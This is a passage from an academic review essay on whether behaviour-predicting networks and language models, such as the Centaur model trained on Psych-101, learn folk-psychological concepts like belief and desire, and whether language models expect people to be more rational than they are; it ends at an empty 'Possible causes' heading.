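There is some evidence of belief states in ordinary language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that simple probes could read belief states from existing models that had processed thousands of symbols from a hidden Markov process. The evidence is weaker for natural text, because nobody knows the true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies 13 groups of features in Google's Gemma-2-9B with a shape that could represent belief states.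 It calls them preliminary evidence, because features can form that shape even when their combination doesn't help prediction.

### A network that predicted orbits

Despite these results, a network may predict well without having found the causes of what it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained on simulated planets moving around their suns. It accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it hadn't encountered. Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, but Newton explained them by forces that also apply to other problems. The study tested whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton.

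They gave the network a small amount of further training on a new task and examined how it generalised, a method they call an inductive bias probe. If the network already represented orbits in terms of Newton's quantities, a few examples of the force on a planet should have been enough for it to predict the remaining forces. They didn't use an ordinary probe to look for forces in the network's activity, because finding them there wouldn't show that the network relied on them.

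The network predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between samples of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions.

In the test for systems with a limited number of states, the researchers label each state 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few examples and see how it labels new ones. To pass, the network should give the same label to inputs that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to inputs that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues tried this with networks trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves, even when the pieces were in different places.

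This resembles merging three rows of the bus table because they give the same forecast for tomorrow. Shai and colleagues' network represented such cases separately, but the two results are compatible. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states, and their method measures what a network stores, while the inductive bias probe measures what it readily uses in a new task. A planet's recent positions may also be enough to predict the next one fairly well without calculating any forces, so failure on the new task doesn't prove that the network had no information about forces.

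A predictor of people might similarly have one set of rules for what people do in shops and another for what they do in court, with no common state for what a person wants. Researchers could test for this with stories like the one about the keys. They would train a network on a few examples of a new label that depends only on whether the woman knows about the move, then check whether it applies the label correctly to a doctor who hasn't read a test result. A network that labelled characters by what they were about to say would fail when the woman and the doctor knew the same kind of thing but were about to say different things.

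Newton's law may also be the wrong standard for judging whether a network is human-like. People predict one another without knowing how brains work, and Churchland would say that folk psychology is at best closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's forces. A network that failed to find the true causes of behaviour might still have found the rough scheme that people use.

### What simulated agents leave out

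Doering and colleagues programmed their simulated pedestrians to act on beliefs and desires. Folk psychology therefore describes the pedestrians' behaviour accurately, so a network that recovers their beliefs and desires could be representing them as people would or just representing them accurately. Experiments with grid worlds and simulated pedestrians can show that a network is able to learn such categories from behaviour, but not which categories it would learn where folk psychology is wrong.

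The range of possible beliefs is also tiny. A pedestrian has only 24 beliefs, each about whether a place is open, while a person can have beliefs about nearly anything, including things the predictor has never encountered. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method of supervising beliefs wouldn't scale to that range. These agents also don't grow up learning to explain themselves in folk terms and then try to live up to their explanations, as McGeer and Zawidzki argue that people do.

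Shai and colleagues note that the full set of probabilities for natural language would be far too large for a network's activity to hold, so a language model could store only a compressed version. Their small networks had room for everything, so they can't show what a network keeps when it can't hold everything.

Simulations could address some of this if researchers programmed agents that folk psychology describes badly. For example, an agent might open drawers purely out of habit and then output "I thought the keys were in there" whenever it found nothing. The researchers would know that no belief about the keys had caused the search. They could train one network on the agent's movements and another on its sentences, then check which network stored the habit.

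## Models fitted to the choices of experimental participants

Psychologists have recorded millions of choices that people made in controlled experiments. A network trained on these records learns from human behaviour, whether or not folk psychology describes that behaviour well. Researchers can test how well the network predicts new participants and whether it behaves like a participant when it makes the choices itself. They can't check its categories against known mental states, as they can with simulated agents, but if the network is small enough, they can work out how it makes its predictions.

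### Networks that predict gambles

Many early studies used gambles, such as a choice between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. In the oldest theory, people multiply the value of each prize by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, changes how both probability and value enter the calculation. People give too much weight to small probabilities, and the value they place on gains and losses follows an S-shaped curve, so a second £100 adds less than the first. Like folk psychology, both theories combine how much someone wants something with how likely they are to get it.

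In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on people's choices in about 13,000 such problems. Oh and Gobet write in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) that this approach captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also recovered the S-shaped curve from the data and showed that the value people give a prize depends on its context.

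This does not show that prediction leads to concepts like belief and desire, because Peterson and colleagues had built some of their networks to calculate a value for each prize and a weight for each probability. The researchers chose those two categories, and the data determined the shapes of the curves. Less restricted networks predicted the choices better. The researchers' final theory blends two value curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the gamble.

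In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas and colleagues (2024) later compared these data with choices made in a laboratory. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, Peterson's online participants chose closer to fifty-fifty than the laboratory participants did. A network trained on the laboratory choices predicted the online ones better once Thomas and colleagues added random errors to its output. The original networks had therefore probably learned, in part, how erratically people answer online, which is true of the participants but isn't part of any theory of what they want.

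Researchers have since used choice-predicting networks mainly to find gaps in existing theories by looking for choices that a network predicts and a theory doesn't. Oh and Gobet describe a network, trained on 82.8 million moves in the board game four-in-a-row, that exposed systematic failures in a model of how players plan ahead. Another study of 90,000 decisions in 2,400 two-player games found that the depth of people's strategic reasoning varies between games more than theories with fixed settings allow.

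### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended this approach from single tasks to any experiment that can be described in words. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, and left all of these fixed. Beside each large grid of numbers W in the network, they added two narrow grids, L₁ and L₂. Where the original layer turns an input X into XW, the new one gives

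Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α sets the strength of the addition. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. The added grids are only eight numbers wide, so together they contain 128,000. Across the whole network, the additions came to 0.15 per cent of the original size.

The researchers trained the added numbers on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. Each document in the collection describes one participant's whole session in English, including the instructions and what the participant saw, chose and received in each round. Only errors in predicting the participant's choices counted in training. Training the resulting model, Centaur, took one pass through the data and about five days on a single processor.

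Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on the choices of 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. A model's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the participant made, averaged over all choices, so lower scores are better. A model that gives two options even odds scores 0.69. Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent for the actual choice, and Llama's score of 0.58 corresponds to 56 per cent. The specialised models in the table are formulas that psychologists developed for particular tasks.

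| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, though the comparison favours it somewhat. Psychologists usually fit the specialised models to each person separately, but this comparison used one set of values for everyone. In the three-option task, the specialised model also used values fitted to a two-option task, and it did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

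The task with a new story is the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks rocket A or B. Each flies to its own planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other rocket's planet otherwise. The player then trades with one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the player takes rocket A, lands on B's planet by chance and finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take rocket A again, while someone who thinks about where the rockets go will switch to B. If the aliens on A's planet now seem worth 0.4 and those on B's planet 0.6, rocket A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and rocket B is worth 0.54.

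Folk psychology predicts that someone who wants treasure and believes that rocket B usually goes to the right planet will switch. Repeating looks more like habit. People differ in how much they do of each, and when Centaur played the task by itself, its runs ranged from pure repeating to pure planning, with mixtures in between.

Centaur was also tested on predicting other people. In an earlier experiment, participants had predicted moves in four economic games, made either by people or by an artificial agent with matched statistics. In the participants' place, Centaur predicted 64 per cent of the human moves but only 35 per cent of the artificial agent's, and the original participants showed the same pattern. This is some evidence for the folk-psychological answer, since Centaur seems to share people's expectations of one another even where those expectations fail. But Centaur was trained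 to copy participants, so it could have copied their mistakes without representing any motives.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

People often repeat themselves, so someone who has pressed the same button nine times may well press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat those models even without a description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models without the participant's earlier choices.

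A check by Binz and colleagues supports part of this. For two experiments, they estimated how well anyone could predict a choice from the question alone, given how inconsistent people are. Centaur beat this supposed limit because it could also use the participant's other answers. When it had to predict each answer separately, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half the limit. But using earlier answers isn't necessarily a shortcut. Someone who has turned down five risky gambles has shown that they dislike risk, and a model that represents this will predict their sixth choice better.

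Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows instructions, using the four tasks in which it had best matched human behaviour. In one condition, they removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did. In another, they replaced the instructions with an instruction to always output the letter J. In the third, they removed everything except the participant's choices.

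Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. But it did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

The order to output J is also a poor test of a predictor. The text after the order shows the participant pressing other buttons and evidently not obeying it, so a good predictor of that participant should ignore it too. The condition with only the choices is more informative, because it shows that a predictor can beat the specialised models using only a participant's sequence of button presses, without any information about what the buttons do.

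Oh and Gobet examined this further with smaller models trained in the same way as Centaur. They divided each document into the instructions I, the things the participant saw S, the outcomes F and the earlier choices C. The strongest version of the shortcut claim is then

Cₜ₊₁ ⊥ {I, S, F} | C₁, …, Cₜ,

which means that once the earlier choices are known, nothing else in the document helps to predict the next one. In about thirty experiments, Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what participants saw and received with neutral placeholders but kept the earlier choices. By their measure, this removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and left them performing below chance.

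The strongest version of the shortcut claim therefore seems to be false for these models. The 75.7 per cent may overstate how much they use the task, because they had not been trained on documents full of placeholders and the unfamiliar format could itself have disrupted their predictions. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the rounds, which made a difference only where earlier answers had determined what came next, not where the rounds were independent. If a model relied only on repeated button presses, there is no obvious reason why shuffling would affect these two kinds of task differently.

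### Predicting choices and producing them

A model can predict a participant's choices well and still be unable to act like one. Suppose a person chooses the left slot machine 50 times and then, when it stops paying, the right one 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a model that used this rule to make its own choices, starting on the left machine, would never switch.

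Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur both at predicting choices and at playing by itself. In a task like this one, the left machine paid out 80 per cent of the time for 50 rounds, and then the machines swapped odds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never switched machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama adapted more like the simulated learner.

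The second task came from Centaur's training data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's own choices didn't show this effect. Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence of humanlike behaviour, since Centaur's average reward was close to people's (54.1 against 52.8) and it explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two findings are compatible, because a model could explore about as much as people do overall without exploring more when it has more choices left. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur was worse than a specialised model both at predicting people and at performing the test.

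Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025), a news report in *Science*, describes critics' complaints that it recalls far too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model isn't subject to the most basic constraints on human thinking, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions make it behave implausibly. An accurate account of people would include that they forget long lists. Centaur may have learned how much participants forgot in particular experiments without learning that human memory is limited.

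Binz and colleagues presented their reaction-time results as a success for Centaur. People usually take longer over more uncertain choices, and a statistical model using the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in participants' reaction times, compared with 75 per cent when it used Llama's. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities as the choice predictions, so the result adds little independent evidence about how Centaur works.

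Centaur's creators don't appear to have published a detailed reply to these criticisms, although Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for advice on using and evaluating the model. The original paper had already described turning Centaur into a theory of human thought as a task for future research.

### The brain-imaging evidence

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with human brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task, and gave Centaur the same sessions as text. For each person and brain region, they fitted a weighted sum of Centaur's internal numbers to two-thirds of the scans and used it to predict the rest. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer they compared (p ≤ 0.001). A specialised learning model did much worse, but it has only a few internal numbers to fit, compared with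 Centaur's thousands.

Da Pelo and colleagues report that Centaur's highest average correlation with the scans was about 0.37, which corresponds to roughly 14 per cent of the variation. The match was closest in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, which participants used to press the buttons. Binz and colleagues suggest this close match may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. Centaur also matched the scans better than Llama did in the accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward.

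In a second comparison, five people had read 1,000 short sentences. The model's match with their brain activity came mostly from Llama. Training on choices raised the correlation by only 0.007 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the improvement wasn't significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that the training hadn't damaged the existing match for language.

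Da Pelo and colleagues argue that such correlations are too easy to obtain. They prompted general-purpose language models to play the two-step task and predict the activity in 14 brain regions at each decision. The predictions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with real scans, although nobody had trained these models on participants' choices.

However, Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure was different. They tested whether a model could predict which regions are more active than others at a given moment, while Binz and colleagues tested whether it could predict how activity in each region changes over time. The instructions also included an example of typical activity in the 14 regions. A model that repeated this example at every decision could score highly on the first measure without predicting any of the changes. The experiment therefore shows that high correlations can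 be easy to obtain, but not that Centaur's were.

The comparison with people's choices in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* has a similar problem. The best general-purpose model scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. But the models had information about the current round's rewards, which participants couldn't have known before choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as poor as a coin toss would score.

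### Networks small enough to read

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar used recurrent networks with only one to four units. A recurrent network takes in one round at a time and carries a few numbers forward to the next. In six tasks where animals or people learned from rewards, these networks often predicted an individual's choices better than the standard formulas and as well as much larger networks. Ji-An and Mattar also worked on Centaur, which has billions of times as many adjustable numbers as these networks.

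With so few units, researchers can plot everything the network does. The standard formula for learning from reward is

V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the current value of an option, r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5 and a win counts as 1, a win raises a value of 0.2 to 0.6 and a value of 0.6 to 0.8. A graph of the change against the starting value is a straight line. The same kind of graph for a one-unit network shows how each outcome changes the subject's preference, and a curved line means that the subject learns at different speeds depending on what they already prefer.

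Ji-An and colleagues found such variable learning rates. They also found that subjects' tendency to repeat a choice depended on how strong their preference already was, and that a reward sometimes left a subject closer to indifference between the options. These strategies look like textbook learning rules with corrections. They differ from beliefs and desires because a single preference combines how likely an option is to produce a reward with how much the subject wants the reward. The category "would buy a taxi ride" in the hotel example similarly combines a guest's belief about the bus with their desire to go out.

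This doesn't show that people generally act without beliefs and desires. A task with two levers and a reward gives subjects little to have beliefs about, and a one-unit network can't store a belief and a desire separately. Larger networks did no better, which suggests that one or a few preferences were enough to predict behaviour in these tasks.

Centaur is too large to read this way, but Binz and colleagues used it to help find a readable theory. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, ranked by reliability, had rated it positively. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because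 a more reliable expert had rated it positively.

The revised theory gives each product the score σT + (1 − σ)E. E is the number of positive ratings. T is the sum of the weights of the experts who gave those ratings, which are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from the best expert to the worst. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, while the second, third and fourth like product B. Then T is 1.125 for A and 0.875 for B, and E is 2 for A and 3 for B. A wins if σ is above 0.8, which means the person puts most of the weight on the experts' reliability. The revised theory fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. Most people would recognise it as a description of someone who trusts some experts more than others, although few would think of the exact weights.

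### Fit, mechanism and folk psychology

A model can fit people's choices, work the way people do, or use the categories of folk psychology, and it can do any one of these without the others. Suppose a woman plays the left of two slot machines three times, wins twice and then loses. The table shows three possible accounts of her. The learning rule starts with a value of 0.5 for each machine and has a learning rate of 0.5. The belief account initially treats every possible win rate as equally likely.

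| Account of her | What it stores | Her next choice | If she hears that the prizes are now worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | The machine she played last | Left | Left |
| Learning rule | Values of 0.44 for left and 0.50 for right | Right | Right, until the values change |
| Belief and desire | Expected win rates of 0.60 for left and 0.50 for right, and her desire for prizes | Left | She stops playing |

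If she plays left again, the habit account and the belief account fit equally well. If habit was the real cause, only the habit account matches the mechanism, and it contains nothing like a belief. The announcement about the prizes distinguishes the two accounts, much as cancelling the bus did for the hotel guests. Most experiments with slot machines contain no such announcement, so we can't tell from a good score on them which account a network has learned.

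*Not Even Wrong* (2025) therefore describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It points out that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people.

Da Pelo and colleagues try to measure how closely Centaur's mechanisms match people's. They list four things that people are thought to need for the two-step task: learning from each outcome, planning with knowledge of where the rockets go, keeping information in mind and having a limited memory. They credit Centaur only with keeping information in mind.

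Some of these judgements are too quick. A transformer can update its estimates in its internal activity while its settings stay fixed during a session, as the networks trained on hidden Markov processes did. So Centaur's fixed settings don't show that it fails the learning requirement. Da Pelo and colleagues also deny that Centaur plans with knowledge of the rockets, because its design has no explicit step for doing so, but they didn't examine its internal activity to see whether it had learned such a step.

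### What Centaur inherits from text

Centaur's base model, Llama, was trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it was trained on participants' choices. That writing contains stories about what people want, and very likely psychology textbooks and descriptions of famous experiments. Binz and colleagues found no sign that Llama had memorised the documents in Psych-101, but it could still have learned from a textbook that people dislike losses. If researchers found a representation of belief in Centaur, they couldn't tell from that finding alone whether it came from training on choices or from folk psychology in the earlier text.

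Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models of different sizes on Psych-101, which provides some evidence about what each kind of training contributes. In familiar experiments, this training improved the scores of their eight main models by 0.19 on average, and afterwards the best and worst of the eight scores were only about 0.03 apart. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched one with 70 billion when enough parameters were added to it.

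Larger models did much better in eighteen new experiments, where the same eight models scored between 0.79 and 1.03. All fourteen models trained on choices had beaten the best model never trained on them in familiar experiments, but only three did so in the new ones. Training on choices therefore seems mainly to have taught the models about particular kinds of experiment. They had probably already learned much of what they could apply to new experiments from text.

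The earlier training could also hide categories that a model would otherwise learn from human behaviour. A model that already has a concept of wanting treasure can reuse it with little further training, while the numbers added to make Centaur may have little capacity to represent an unfamiliar alternative. Finding folk-psychological representations in Centaur would therefore be weak evidence about what a network would learn from behaviour alone.

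The networks that Peterson and Ji-An trained avoid this problem because they were not trained on text, but each modeled only a narrow kind of choice. Binz and colleagues suggest training networks of other designs from scratch on Psych-101, and using sparse autoencoders to examine Centaur. If researchers also applied the same method to Llama, features found only in Centaur would be candidates for what it had learned from the choices.

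## How rational language models expect people to be

People tend to expect others to choose more sensibly than they do. In David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich's 2006 study of gambles, participants correctly predicted whether others would seek or avoid risk, but underestimated how strongly. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested whether language models have similar expectations in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025). Where people's expectations differ from actual behaviour, a model can't match both. Matching the expectations would suggest that it represents minds as people do, and matching the behaviour would suggest that it represents them more accurately.

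Suppose one gambling machine pays $40 for certain and another pays either $100 or nothing, with equal odds. The risky machine's average payout, or expected value, is $50, so someone maximising expected value would choose it. Suppose 60 out of 100 people take the $40, but people asked to guess this number say 45. A model that predicts 60 matches how people behave, and one that predicts 45 matches how they expect others to behave. A model that predicts 0 represents everyone as maximising expected value, which is more rational than people are or expect others to be.

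### Choosing, imitating and predicting

Researchers can ask a model which machine it would choose, which it would choose if it were a typical participant, or which a participant will choose. Studies often mix these questions, although only the last directly tests what the model expects of people. An accountant might choose the risky machine herself while knowing that her brother will take the $40. If she tried to answer as he would, she would have to use what she knows about him, but her own habit of calculating might affect her answer. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural tests for AI models, therefore separates predicting or simulating a person from making decisions to achieve a goal.

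Liu and colleagues asked models to predict one person's choice, to predict the percentage of people who would choose each machine, and to act as a participant. But the prompt for the third task only tells the model that "you" must choose and never mentions a participant, so the task measures the model's own choices more than its imitation of anyone.

### Predicting gambles

Liu and colleagues took 9,831 gambles from the roughly 13,000 problems on which Peterson and colleagues had trained their networks. At least 15 people had answered each of the 9,831. Liu and colleagues asked five language models either to give only an answer or to reason step by step first. The table gives the correlations for predictions of one person's choice, where 1 is perfect agreement.

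| Model | With people's choices, answer only | With people's choices, after reasoning | With expected value, answer only | With expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

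People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. That figure appears to count only which machine most people chose in each gamble, and by that count people went against expected value in about 26 per cent of gambles. After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted the choice with the lower expected value in only about 3 per cent. The table's columns on people's choices, however, seem to use the share of people who chose each machine, so we can't conclude from GPT-4o's 0.61 and the human 0.48 that GPT-4o predicts people better than the expected-value rule would.

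Models that answered without reasoning predicted people's choices poorly, and their answers were also far from expected value. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's answers. According to the best-fitting theory, the model usually used probabilities as stated but sometimes ignored them. A model that ignored probabilities would treat a one-in-ten chance of $100 like an even chance, and might predict that people would prefer it to a certain $40.

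After GPT-4o reasoned, the percentages it predicted for people had a correlation of about 0.85 with expected value, and its own choices had a correlation of 0.93. Its predictions of people were very similar to its own choices. The model may have worked out the best choice and then attributed it to the person, much as people do in mental simulation. But a model that applied a theory of rational choice to everyone would give the same results.

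GPT-4o could also make less rational predictions. When the prompt described the chooser as a man or woman of a given age, the predictions' correlation with expected value was about 0.97. When the prompt described a monkey instead, that correlation fell to 0.87, while the correlation with real human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. Random errors would normally have lowered both correlations, so the model seems to have had some information about how people's choices depart from expected value that it didn't use when the prompt described a person.

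The wording of the prompt may explain part of the result. In the prompt, the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which a model could reasonably take to mean following expected value. The person also receives a tenth of the winnings as a bonus, and no bonus if the result is negative. Suppose one machine pays $10 for certain, while the other wins $50 or loses $40 with equal odds. The first has the higher expected value, $10 against $5, but its bonus is only $1, while the second machine's bonus averages $2.50 because the player doesn't have to pay for a loss. If the participants played on these terms, some of the choices that count as irrational were sensible.

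Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the models' predictions with people's predictions for the same gambles. Their first study therefore shows that the models expected people to be more rational than they are, but it doesn't show that the models expected as much rationality as people do. A model that almost never predicts a departure from expected value may well expect more rationality than people would.

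### Inferring what people like

The second study looked at the reverse problem of inferring someone's preferences from their choices. It used a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which participants ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes a single black sweet when they could have had both a red one and a brown one probably likes black sweets, but we learn nothing about their preferences if they take the only bag available.

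A standard theory of how people make such inferences assumes that a chooser usually, but not always, takes the option they value most. The probability of choosing option j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where Uⱼ is the total value of the items in option j and the sum covers all the options. Suppose a red sweet and a brown sweet are each worth 1 to the chooser. If a black sweet is also worth 1, the chance of taking it over the other two is e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 0.27. If it is worth 3, the chance is e³/(e³ + e²), or 0.73. Someone who sees this choice should therefore multiply the odds that black is worth 3 rather than 1 by about 2.7.

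Liu and colleagues had the models compare every pair of the 47 choices and used the answers to make rankings. After reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, expect others to act rationally. But people's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the best rational theories, so a model could match people here just by applying such a theory.

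A version with electric shocks instead of sweets is more informative, because people's rankings departed further from the rational theories. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's and 0.74 with those of the closest rational theory, and the other four models were also closer to people. This favours the folk-psychological answer, although the models and people may only share a rule of thumb, such as counting the shocks someone avoided. The study can't test the accurate answer, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare the inferences with what any chooser liked.

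### Guessing what others will guess

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models often lose a guessing game because they expect too much logic from their opponents. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is half and everyone picks at random, the average will be about 50, so the best pick is about 25. A player who expects others to work this out should pick about 12, and the same reasoning can continue down to 0.

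In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues repeated 16 earlier experiments, replacing one human player with a language model. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash generally picked lower numbers than people had, while Llama 3.1 8B usually picked higher ones. The researchers took the low numbers as a sign that models overestimate their opponents.

But the winning number is also well below the human average. In one experiment, students averaged 27.05 and the target was half the group's average. If 17 such students play against a model that picks x, the target is half of (17 × 27.05 + x)/18, and the model matches it by picking about 13. The table gives the same calculation for the four 18-player experiments that have a human average for comparison, along with the average picks of the four models other than Llama.

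| Opponents | Target | Human average | Best pick | Models' average picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Half the average | 27.1 | 13 | 10 to 17 |
| Students | Two-thirds | 36.7 | 24 | 10 to 21 |
| First-year economics students | Two-thirds | 29.3 | 19 | 14 to 24 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | Two-thirds | 19.0 | 12 | 3 to 7 |

All four models picked too low in the second and fourth experiments. Three of the models picked slightly too high against the economics students, as if they had underestimated their opponents. Individual guesses varied a good deal around these averages, so a model with a good average may have made few good guesses. The February 2025 version of the study doesn't report how often the models would have won.

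The picks are harder to interpret because the prompt describes the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, then asks for the model's own number. The model therefore has to choose, imitate and predict at once. In one case, where the opponents had scored low on a test of reflective thinking, Claude wrote that it too tended to go with its first instinct, and picked 35.

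The models were not always too rational. With only two players, the lower number is always closer to two-thirds of the average, so a player who picks 0 can't lose. For example, if the picks are 20 and 30, the target is 16.7, so 20 wins. Yet the models' average picks in these games ranged from 10 to 46.

Some of the models' expectations about emotion differed from how people behave. The earlier research found that angry people pick higher numbers than people in a neutral mood, but sadness makes little difference. All five models picked higher numbers against angry opponents, but three also did so against sad ones. Gemini's average rose from 7 against neutral opponents to 26 against sad ones. People might also expect sadness to impair judgement, and so make the same mistake as the models, but Alekseenko and colleagues didn't test what people expect.

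The later journal version used some newer models. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick alongside the two GPT-4o models, and reports the same general conclusion.

### Newer studies of models' own choices

Most later studies test what models would choose themselves. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sixteen questions from psychology. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave mostly humanlike answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all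 ten belief questions.

One kind of preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky. Someone who has just received $1,000 can take another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. Someone who has just received $2,000 can lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the certain option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble gives an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second.

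This result is consistent with the finding that larger models follow expected value more closely, because the two options have the same expected value and a model that chose only by expected value could pick either. Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational if it shows a consistent dislike of risk. The questions are also famous, so the models' training text may have included how people usually answer them.

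Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors. This reduced rational answers about preferences by only 3.9 percentage points and had no significant effect on answers about beliefs. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, although the paper is newer.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people on a task in which a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The models' choices were near-optimal. They nearly always bet on the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was six to four. But people raised their bets as the odds improved, while the models changed theirs much less. Two models bet about 90 per cent of their points at every split.

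More recent models also tend to choose by expected value. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three pairs of gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which all reason before they answer, correlated with expected value at 0.86 to 1. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from expected value. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to people, at 0.42. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless prompted to do otherwise.

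These findings about models' own choices probably still apply to the reasoning models of 2026. It is much less clear whether those models still predict that people will act more rationally than they do, since nobody appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' prediction tests on them. We can't tell this from the models' own choices, because a model that always takes the risky machine might, like the accountant, correctly predict that most people won't.

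### Possible causes

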